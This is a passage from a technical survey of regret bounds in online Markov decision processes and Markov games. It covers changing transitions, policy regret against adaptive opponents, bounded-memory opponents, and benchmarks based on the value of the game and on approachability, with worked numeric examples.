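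Revealing the transitions also helps in the setting that Liu and colleagues study. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, their algorithm's regret against the best Markov policy is of order √(H⁴S²AK), up to logarithms. This holds even if the opponent's policy reacts to the learner's actions within the episode. The result is consistent with the three-step example because Liu and colleagues hold the opponent's policy fixed when they evaluate a comparison policy, not the transitions that it produced. In the three-step example, if the opponent's policy is always to send the occupied room to the state with reward 0, "always L" and "always R" would also have received 0, so the learner's regret under this definition is zero.

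Because of the exponential lower bound, Tian and colleagues measured regret against the value of the game instead. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) achieves regret of order √K under this measure.

### Competing with policies that remember

When the transitions change, the best Markov policy may be a poor benchmark. In the earlier five-episode example from Wang and colleagues, the learner makes its last decision in the same state under both sets of transitions, but the correct action depends on which set is in effect. A learner could have no regret against the best Markov policy and still lose 0.4 per episode compared with a policy that remembers an earlier state.

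Wang and colleagues therefore compare the learner with policies that may use everything seen so far in the episode. For an oblivious opponent and a learner that sees only its own path, they prove upper and lower bounds of order

√((SA)^H K),

which match up to logarithms.

Their algorithm never estimates the transitions. The probability of a complete path through an episode is the product of the learner's action probabilities and the unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm divides the observed loss by the action probabilities alone and records the result for that path. It can leave out the transition probabilities because each path already occurs in proportion to them. It then picks the policy that minimizes the estimated total loss plus an entropy term, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

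For S = A = 2 and H = 10, (SA)^H is 4^10, or about 1.05 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate is then 1,024√K, so average regret per episode falls below 1 only after about a million episodes. Each extra step multiplies that number of episodes by four, and for H = 20 it is about a trillion. The lower bound on regret is √((SA)^H K)/128, or 8√K here, and it holds once K exceeds 4(SA)^H ln K, which is about 76 million episodes. For shorter runs, Wang and colleagues show that regret can be linear in K, up to logarithms.

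Memory can also make the benchmark unreasonably strong, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. In each episode, the opponent flips a coin H times, revealing the flips one by one, and the learner earns 1 if it guesses the last one correctly. Any learner is right half the time. With H = 30 and K = 1,000 episodes, the sequence of the first 29 flips is almost certainly different in every episode. A policy chosen in hindsight can use that sequence to look up the right final guess for each episode, so it earns 1,000 and the learner's regret is about 500. Liu and colleagues' lower bound on regret, of order min{K, 2^H}, applies even if the opponent reveals its policy after every episode.

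No learner could have predicted the flips, so this regret doesn't measure how well it learned. In the five-episode example, though, the early state indicates which action is right. A benchmark with unlimited memory counts both kinds of regret, and part of the factor (SA)^H comes from competing with lookup tables.

### When only some transitions change

In many problems, most transitions are stable. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a communication network with one vulnerable router. In their model, the transitions may change arbitrarily at Λ steps of each episode and are fixed but unknown at the others.

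They restore a fixed object for the learner to optimise by splitting the occupancy measure according to what happens at the changeable steps. Let c be one possible outcome of those steps, such as "from room L, action a led to the paying state". Let ϱ_k(c) be the probability that the transitions of episode k assign to these moves, and let μ(s, a, c) be the probability that the policy goes through c and then takes action a in state s, if the moves in c were certain to succeed. The policy's occupancy measure in episode k is then

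q_k(s, a) = Σ_c μ(s, a, c) ϱ_k(c).

Only ϱ_k changes between episodes, so the learner can treat it as part of the changing losses and optimise over μ, much as algorithms for fixed transitions optimise over q.

Against policies with memory, the part of the regret bound that depends on Λ is of order H S^Λ √(S A^(Λ+1) K), or H√(S^(Λ+2) A^(Λ+1) K) if the changeable steps are consecutive. With S = A = 2 and H = 10, this part is 57√K for one changeable step, 226√K for three consecutive ones and about 14,500√K for all nine. The abstract's bound for consecutive steps is smaller by a factor of √S, but the theorem and its choice of learning rate support the larger one.

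When the Λ steps that can change are consecutive, a second algorithm competes with Markov policies and has regret of order H√(S³A^(Λ+1)K), plus terms that do not depend on Λ. The power of S no longer depends on Λ, but the algorithm is not efficient to run. If the learner does not know which steps can change, it can run a copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps and use Exp3 to choose among the copies. Regret then grows with K as K^(2/3) instead of √K.

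Another approach limits the total amount of change. The corruption C measures the total departure of the transitions from some fixed transition probabilities over all episodes. Schlisselberg and colleagues report that Tiancheng Jin and colleagues proved in 2023 that regret of order √K + C is possible. If an opponent completely disrupts one step in 1,000 out of a million episodes, C is of order 1,000, about the same size as √K. If it disrupts that step in every episode, C is of order K and the bound is uninformative, whereas the bound for Λ = 1 still grows like √K. The bound that uses C can be better when every step drifts slightly, because C may then be small even though every step counts as changeable.

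In two 2009 papers, Yu and Mannor allowed both rewards and transitions to change. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that the regret bound in that work grows with the variation in the transitions and can be linear in T. The bound is therefore useful when the environment changes slowly, but it does not show that regret vanishes for every oblivious sequence.

### Are oblivious rewards and transitions enough?

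Even when the opponent fixes both the reward functions and the transition probabilities in advance, the learner needs some way to recover from its mistakes, such as mixing or restarts, to avoid linear regret. Yang and Wang write that no-regret algorithms for online MDPs exist whenever both are fixed in advance. This is false in general, because the hallway with two permanent rooms meets that condition and still forces linear regret.

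If every policy mixes, the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proves the statement under full information. The statement also holds when the learner sees only its own rewards and states, as long as the numbers of states and actions stay fixed while T grows. The learner can treat each deterministic policy as one action of a bandit problem and keep each choice for a block of about T^(1/3) steps. There are about T^(2/3) blocks, and starting a block in the wrong state adds at most a constant multiple of τ to the regret. Running Exp3 over the blocks adds regret of the same order, T^(2/3). A fine grid of policies extends the argument to randomised policies.

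This proves only that such an algorithm exists, because a bandit problem with A^S actions is usually far too large to solve in practice. Yang and Wang say that no polynomial-time solution exists when an oblivious opponent controls both rewards and transitions. This claim is slightly stronger than what Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved, because their result assumes that noisy parities are hard to learn.

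With restarts, regret per episode also tends to zero for any fixed H, by the upper bound of Wang and colleagues, but this limit describes what happens when K is large compared with an exponential function of H. A learner facing the 30-digit lock has an oblivious opponent and a fresh start in every episode, but after a million episodes it has tried at most 0.1% of the codes.

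## Benchmarks for an opponent that reacts

The two-room proof compares the learner with the policies "always name L" and "always name R". If the learner had followed either policy, it would have earned nothing, because the opponent would have kept the reward in the other room. The proof is still valid, but its measure of regret includes rewards that no policy could have collected.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, raise this objection for problems without states. They point out that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual actions while the learner secretly takes different ones. A learner can also do badly and still have low regret. Suppose both rooms give a reward of 0 after the learner names L and 1 after it names R. A learner who always names L gets nothing, but every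 other policy also gets nothing on the resulting list of zeros. The learner therefore has zero regret, though it has only found out "how to make its competitors look bad".

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose to credit each comparison policy with what it would have earned had the opponent been reacting to it. Write r_t^π for the reward function that the opponent would have set at step t if the learner had followed π from the start. In an online MDP, the policy regret is then

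max over π of E[ Σ r_t^π(s_t^π, a_t^π) ] − E[ Σ r_t(s_t, a_t) ].

This regret differs from ordinary regret only in its first term, where r_t^π replaces r_t. Against an oblivious opponent, the two reward functions are the same, so the two regrets are equal.

In the two-room game, the opponent sets the reward in the occupied room to 0 against every policy. The learner and the comparison policy therefore both earn 0, so every learner has zero policy regret. Policy regret is also zero against the weaker opponent that sees only which room the learner last named, because every learner and every comparison policy then earns 0.05 per step.

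Conversely, ordinary regret can be zero even when a fixed policy would have earned more than the learner. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that looks only at the learner's first action. In the two-room example, suppose both rooms give a reward of 0 at step 1. If the learner names L at that step, both rooms give 0 at every later step, and if it names R, both give 1. The opponent knows the algorithm and punishes whichever name the learner is more likely to choose first, here L. Because both rooms always give the same reward, every policy earns exactly what the learner earned on the rewards that occurred, and ordinary regret is zero. But the learner's expected total is at most (T − 1)/2, while always naming R would have earned T − 1.

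| Opponent in the two-room MDP, T = 1,001 | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the room the learner is not in | at least 500 | 0 |
| Sets all later rewards according to the first action | 0 | at least 500 |

If the learner has A actions, the opponent can choose to give rewards only if the learner's first action was the one it was least likely to take. Policy regret is then at least (1 − 1/A)(T − 1). Dinh and colleagues use such an opponent to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in online MDPs either.

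The second opponent resembles the MDP with two permanent rooms, since one early choice has a lasting effect in both. In the MDP, that effect is part of the state, so the comparison policy can avoid it and ordinary regret includes the loss. With the second opponent, the choice changes the reward functions instead, and ordinary regret misses the loss because it holds those functions fixed.

Low regret of one kind therefore does not imply low regret of the other. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total reward with what the best fixed policy would have collected from the rewards that actually occurred. Policy regret instead uses what the best fixed policy would have earned if the learner had followed it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. A shop manager whose rival cuts prices in response to full shelves usually cares about policy regret.

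Policy regret is harder to compute than ordinary regret. The list of rewards and the transition probabilities are enough to compute ordinary regret, but policy regret also requires knowing what the opponent would have done in situations that never arose.

### A case where no learner can have both

The two goals sometimes conflict. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. To complete the example, suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 and the cooperator earns 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

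Over 1,000 rounds, "always cooperate" would earn 600 against this opponent and "always defect" would earn about 201. A learner that always cooperates therefore has no policy regret against these two policies. But its ordinary regret is 400, because defecting against the 1,000 recorded acts of cooperation would have earned 1,000.

Defecting gives the learner 0.4 more reward than cooperating when the opponent cooperates, and 0.2 more when the opponent defects. Each time the learner cooperates, it adds at least 0.2 to its ordinary regret against "always defect". To keep that regret sublinear, it has to defect in almost every round. Its reward is then about 0.2 per round, and its policy regret is about 0.4 per round. So no learner can keep both kinds of regret sublinear against tit-for-tat. This example shows that low policy regret does not in general imply low ordinary regret, a question that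 *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) addresses.

### Opponents with bounded memory

The opponent whose rewards always depend on the learner's first action proves that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Arora and colleagues give a second example, in which the opponent does not permanently punish the first action. This opponent runs its own copy of Exp3 on the learner's record and sets each action's reward to 1 minus the probability that the copy gives it. If the learner also runs Exp3, its probabilities drift towards equality, and it loses about 1/A at every step. If it had stuck to one action, the copy would have shifted away from that action, and the action's reward would have risen towards 1.

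Bounded memory is what makes low policy regret possible again. Suppose there are no states, and the reward at each step depends only on the current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues convert any bandit algorithm that has low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the T steps into batches of b steps each, with b larger than m.
2. At the start of a batch, ask the bandit algorithm for an action and repeat that action throughout the batch.
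3. At the end, report the batch's average reward to the bandit algorithm as a single observation.

After the first m steps of a batch, the opponent remembers nothing except the repeated action. It therefore pays what it would have paid someone who had taken that action from the beginning. Only the first m steps can differ, each by at most 1. If the bandit algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret against any constant action is at most

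b·R(T/b) + mT/b + b.

Long batches leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn, while short ones mean that the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch for a larger share of the steps. With Exp3, for which R(J) is √(7JA ln A), the best b is of order T^(1/3) and the policy regret is of order T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to know m, but knowing it allows a better bound. For two actions and a million steps, a batch length of 47 bounds the policy regret per step by 0.043 if m = 1 and 0.23 if m = 10. A learner that knew m was 10 could use batches of about 345 steps and lower the bound to 0.087.

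A learner could instead add its last m actions to the state, as with the penalty for changing actions. But with A actions there are A^m possible histories, which is a million when A = 10 and m = 6.

Policy regret in an online MDP can be low even when the opponent reacts to the learner. If every policy mixes and the opponent reacts only to the last m states and actions, the impractical block method for changing transitions, which runs Exp3 over whole policies, still works. Each batch then adds m plus a constant multiple of τ to the regret, and policy regret against deterministic policies still grows only as T^(2/3) for fixed S and A.

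The memory limit has to cover every way the opponent could carry information forward. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues warn that players can store information about the distant past in their own recent actions. For example, an opponent that punishes the learner whenever it did so in the previous round looks back only one round, but once it punishes the learner, it does so in every later round. Arora and colleagues' definition excludes this opponent because it measures memory by how far back the reward depends on the learner's actions.

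Liu and colleagues instead require memory to fade. Once the last n rounds are fixed, earlier history may change the probability of an action only by a factor between 1 − γ^(n+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(n+1)), for some γ below 1. With γ = ½ and n = 9, the change is at most about 0.1%. In return, they use a stronger benchmark, a sequence of strategies that may themselves react to the history and change over time. They prove that sublinear regret against this benchmark requires the comparison strategies to change slowly, and both these strategies and the opponents to have imperfect memory. If the opponents' strategies also change slowly, one of their algorithms reaches an average regret of ε after on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ measures the total change in the opponents' and the comparison strategies. For a given Δ, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds.

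### Opponents that react to the learner's policy

In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study policy regret when the game has states and restarts every episode. The opponent has B actions, which affect the rewards and the transitions, and the learner sees which ones it takes. Before each episode, the opponent chooses a policy by a rule that may depend on all the learner's policies so far, including the one for the coming episode.

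This order of moves resembles a leader announcing a plan to a follower. If the follower then does what is best for itself, the benchmark is the most the leader could earn by committing to a single plan, which economists call the Stackelberg value. A learner with low policy regret earns nearly that much per episode without knowing the follower's aims beforehand.

The main results follow, with S counting the states at each step of an episode, and logarithms and constants left out.

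| How the opponent chooses its policy | Policy regret over K episodes |
|---|---|
| From all the learner's past policies | at least K |
| Without reacting, but differently in each episode | at least √(K(SA/H)^H) |
| From the learner's current policy, by a fixed rule | at least min{K, A^(HS)} |
| The same, with a consistent rule | at most H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BK) |

The opponent in the second row is oblivious, and it is hard to learn against for the same reason as the combination lock with changing transitions. (A summary in the paper gives this bound with (SA)^H, but the theorem supports only the smaller figure.)

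In an example for the third row, the opponent cooperates with exactly one secret policy and blocks all others, even those that differ from it in a single state. The learner can only try policies one at a time, and with two states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2^20 deterministic policies, about a million. Nguyen-Tang and Arora add that it doesn't help if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, because the learner still doesn't know how the opponent would react to an untried policy. For ordinary regret, the same revelation was enough to bring the rate down to √K.

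A consistent opponent must give the same reply in state s at step h to any two learner policies that agree there. The learner therefore has to learn only one reply for each step, state and action, which makes 40 replies in the example instead of a million. With B = 2, the main term of the regret bound is about 1,265√K, which after a million episodes is about 1.3 per episode, out of a possible reward of 10.

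An opponent that plans ahead will often violate consistency, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider the condition natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests, since arbitrary replies would not help it. Suppose the opponent chooses at step one which room the game moves to, and the learner acts in that room at step two. The opponent's best first move depends on what the learner would do in each room. It can therefore have different best first moves against two policies that agree at step one and differ at step two, which consistency forbids. The guarantee therefore does not cover many of the followers that make the Stackelberg benchmark interesting. Nguyen-Tang and Arora do allow small departures from consistency, but these increase the regret bound by an amount proportional to their size times K.

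If the opponent also remembers the policies from the previous m − 1 episodes, its replies can be outdated for up to m − 1 episodes after each change of policy, so the learner has to change policy rarely. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give an algorithm for this case that still achieves a rate of √K. Its regret bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits a state-action pair, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 multiplies the bound by 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable but have not proved it. Their algorithms also have to search through all A^(HS) policies.

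Both players in these results choose actions from the current state alone. Liu and colleagues (2022) instead study Markov games in which the opponent uses the same unknown policy in every episode, but that policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. They show that regret against the best Markov policy is then at least of order min{K, 2^H}. Because the opponent's policy is the same in every episode, this is policy regret as well as ordinary regret. The opponent's memory within the episode acts as a hidden state, so the learner faces a partially observable MDP.

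*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* allows hidden states and memory within an episode, but requires the learner's observations over a few steps to reveal enough about the hidden state. It also replaces consistency with smoothness, so that a small change in how the learner's behaviour appears to the opponent may change the reply only slightly. The algorithm works in stages of increasing length:

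1. It fits a model of the game and of the opponent's reactions to all the data so far, and keeps every model that fits nearly as well.
2. Among these models, it picks the one that promises the highest reward, together with the policy that would earn it.
3. It follows this policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, until the opponent is reacting to this policy alone.
4. It then records up to twice as many episodes as the previous stage allowed, and stops early if the data contradict the chosen model.

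The early stop prevents the learner from staying with a badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of all episodes. Policy regret is then of order √K, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in K. The lower bound comes from an opponent that never reacts, so it reflects the difficulty of learning the game and does not measure how much the reactions add to that difficulty.

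Because the reaction rule stays the same over time, this rate is better than the T^(2/3) that Arora and colleagues obtained for an opponent that may change its rule at every step. Nguyen-Tang and Arora cite a 2014 result that policy regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable in bandit problems of that kind. Like consistency, the smoothness condition is limited because it does not let the opponent's reply at a given step depend on what the learner plans to do later.

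### An opponent that is learning too

Dinh and colleagues assume that the opponent wants the learner to earn as little as possible, and they make no assumption about memory. Their online MDP has fixed transitions, full information and a mixing time τ. At each step the opponent picks one of N given reward functions, or a mixture of them. It is also a no-regret learner, so over time it does nearly as well as if it had used its best single reward function throughout. After each step it sees the stationary distribution of the learner's policy, but not the learner's state.

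Let v be the highest average reward that some policy can guarantee when the opponent then picks the worst reward function for it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v is also the lowest average reward to which a single mixture can hold every policy. The bound on policy regret compares both the learner and the best fixed policy with v:

1. The learner runs MDP-E. This opponent knows the learner's policies but not its trajectory, so the ordinary regret bound holds, and the learner earns nearly as much as the best policy for the average of the rewards that occurred. Some policy earns at least v on any such average.
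2. If the learner had followed a fixed policy π, the opponent would have learned to hold it down. Under its stationary distribution, π would have earned at most vT + √(T ln N / 2).
3. Policy regret is therefore at most the sum of the two players' errors, plus a start-up term.

Dinh and colleagues use the original analysis of MDP-E to obtain a bound of order √(T log N) + τ²√(T log A). The corrected version of that analysis reduces the τ² factor to τ^(3/2).

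In the two-room MDP, let the opponent choose whether to place the reward in L or R. A policy that flips a coin earns ½ per step whatever the opponent does, and no policy can guarantee more in the long run, so v is ½. Over 10,000 steps, MDP-E earns at least about 4,886, by the earlier bound for this MDP. The best fixed policy would have earned at most about 5,080, so policy regret is at most about 195, or 0.02 per step. The policy "always name L" would have earned at most about 580, because the opponent would soon have learned to place the reward in R.

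The proof works even though this opponent may remember everything, because its hostility keeps any fixed policy from earning much more than v. The learner therefore only has to earn v itself. The argument would fail against tit-for-tat, which rewards a policy of cooperation with far more than the learner could secure against a hostile opponent. It would also fail if the opponent saw the learner's room, since MDP-E would then lose its guarantee.

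Dinh and colleagues also give a variant, MDP-OOE, that starts with a few actions in each state and adds others only when they become part of a best response. Its bound replaces log A with k log k, where k is the number of times the set of actions in use changes. This is an improvement if the equilibrium of the game involves few actions. If the algorithm adds every action, the bound contains A log A and is worse than MDP-E's.

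### The value of the game

The number v is useful beyond this proof. In any two-player Markov game, the value is the highest expected reward that the learner can guarantee when the opponent does its worst. A learner that knew the game could play a policy that secures this amount against every opponent. One that has to learn the game as it goes can measure its regret against the value:

Σ (V* − V_k),

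where V* is the value and V_k is the expected reward of the learner's policy in episode k, given what the opponent does in that episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that this equals policy regret against an opponent that always gives the most damaging reply to the learner's current policy.

Tian and colleagues achieve regret of order K^(2/3) by this measure, with a learner that sees only its own rewards and states. The learner cannot work out the transition probabilities, because they depend on actions it does not see. Their algorithm, V-ol, avoids this problem by running a separate bandit algorithm in each state. Each bandit algorithm receives as feedback the reward plus an optimistic estimate of the next state's value.

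The bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has. Tian and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that takes the opponent's actions as input. Its regret is of order √(H⁵SABK), where B is the number of opponent actions, or of joint actions if there are several opponents. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so the √B factor in this second bound is about 316.

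The power 2/3 comes from estimates that lag behind the opponent. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* illustrates this with a state that the learner visits in every episode. Suppose the state gives a reward of 1 for the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 for the last 10,000. The running average never falls below 0.99, so the feedback passed back to earlier decisions shows a total loss of at most 100 when the true loss is 10,000. If the learner averages over only the last W episodes, the lag adds about W to the regret, and the noisier estimates add about K/√W. The best compromise is W = K^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order.

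The paper's algorithm avoids this compromise by keeping a large collection of candidate value tables, each with its own policy, and judging them by the total reward of whole episodes. Its regret is of order H^(3/2)S√(AK), where S is the total number of states across all steps. There may be up to (HK + 1)^S tables, so the algorithm is not practical.

For games without restarts, Dinh and colleagues cite the UCSG algorithm. If it can observe the opponent's actions, its regret against the value is of order D³S⁵A + DS√(AT), where D plays a role like that of the diameter. With D = S = 10 and A = 2, the first term alone is 200 million.

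A guarantee against the value holds whatever the opponent does, but it may be very weak. If the opponent in the two-room MDP can see the learner's room, the value is 0, because the opponent could always reward the other room. A learner that earns nothing then has no regret by this measure, even if the opponent rewards L at every step and "always name L" would have earned 0.95 per step. Yu and colleagues therefore consider a strategy designed for the worst case too conservative when the opponent is not hostile.

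One remedy is to let the benchmark depend on what the opponent did. The paper on √K regret uses the empirical Nash value, citing an earlier paper as its source. This is the value of the game when the opponent can use, in each state, only action probabilities that it used there in some episode. If the opponent keeps to a single policy, the learner competes with the best response to that policy, as in ordinary regret.

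But the empirical Nash value does not depend on how often the opponent used each policy. Suppose the opponent places a reward of 1 in one of two rooms, L or R, in each episode, and the learner guesses which. If the reward is in L in all but one of a million episodes, always guessing L collects 999,999. The empirical Nash value is only ½ per episode, because the opponent used both rooms at least once, so a learner that collects 500,000 has no regret by this benchmark.

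### A benchmark that uses frequencies

Mannor and Shimkin's benchmark is the best response to an opponent that acts at random in each state with the observed frequencies. In their 2003 paper, *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes*, they start from the fact that the learner can always secure the value of the game, but may want more when the opponent is not playing the strategy worst for the learner. In general, no learner can be sure of matching the best response, so Mannor and Shimkin (2001), in *Adaptive Strategies and Regret Minimization in Arbitrarily Varying Markov Environments*, lower the benchmark just enough to make it attainable, through a step called convexification.

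The earlier game with stages of different lengths shows why this is necessary. A learner that played row 2 in the first half and row 1 in the second met the benchmark in each half, but over the whole run it earned only 0.3 per unit of time, against a benchmark of 0.5. Yu and colleagues report similar conclusions for games with stages of different lengths.

Convexification counts every average of acceptable results as acceptable too, so 0.3 becomes a success. The set of acceptable results then has no dents: it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Mannor and Shimkin's learner can reach such a set using approachability, a method that David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s. For a game played in rounds, it works like this:

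1. After each round, the learner calculates its average result so far, which consists of its average reward and the frequencies of the opponent's actions.
2. If this average is in the target set, the learner may play anything.
3. If not, it finds the nearest point of the set and draws a plane through that point, at right angles to the line from its own average.
4. It then plays so that the expected result of the next round lies on the target's side of the plane, whatever the opponent does.

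Each round pulls the average back towards the set, and after n rounds the remaining distance is of order 1/√n. The learner can always find a suitable strategy for step 4 if the set is convex and contains, for each possible random opponent, a result that the learner could achieve against that opponent, which the best response provides. For games with states, Mannor and Shimkin assume that play can always return to a fixed state, so that the time between two visits to it can serve as a round.

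The convexified benchmark is always at least the value of the game, because the best response to any opponent earns at least the value, and so does any average of best responses. It can be much higher. If the opponent in the game with stages always plays column 2, the benchmark is 1 per unit of time, but the value is at most 0.067 because the learner can earn no more than that against column 1.

In exchange, the learner is no longer guaranteed rewards that depended on the order of the opponent's actions. It may also earn less than the best response to the observed frequencies would, even when the opponent is acting at random with those frequencies. If the opponent alone controls the transitions, the original benchmark is already convex, so the learner loses nothing by this step.
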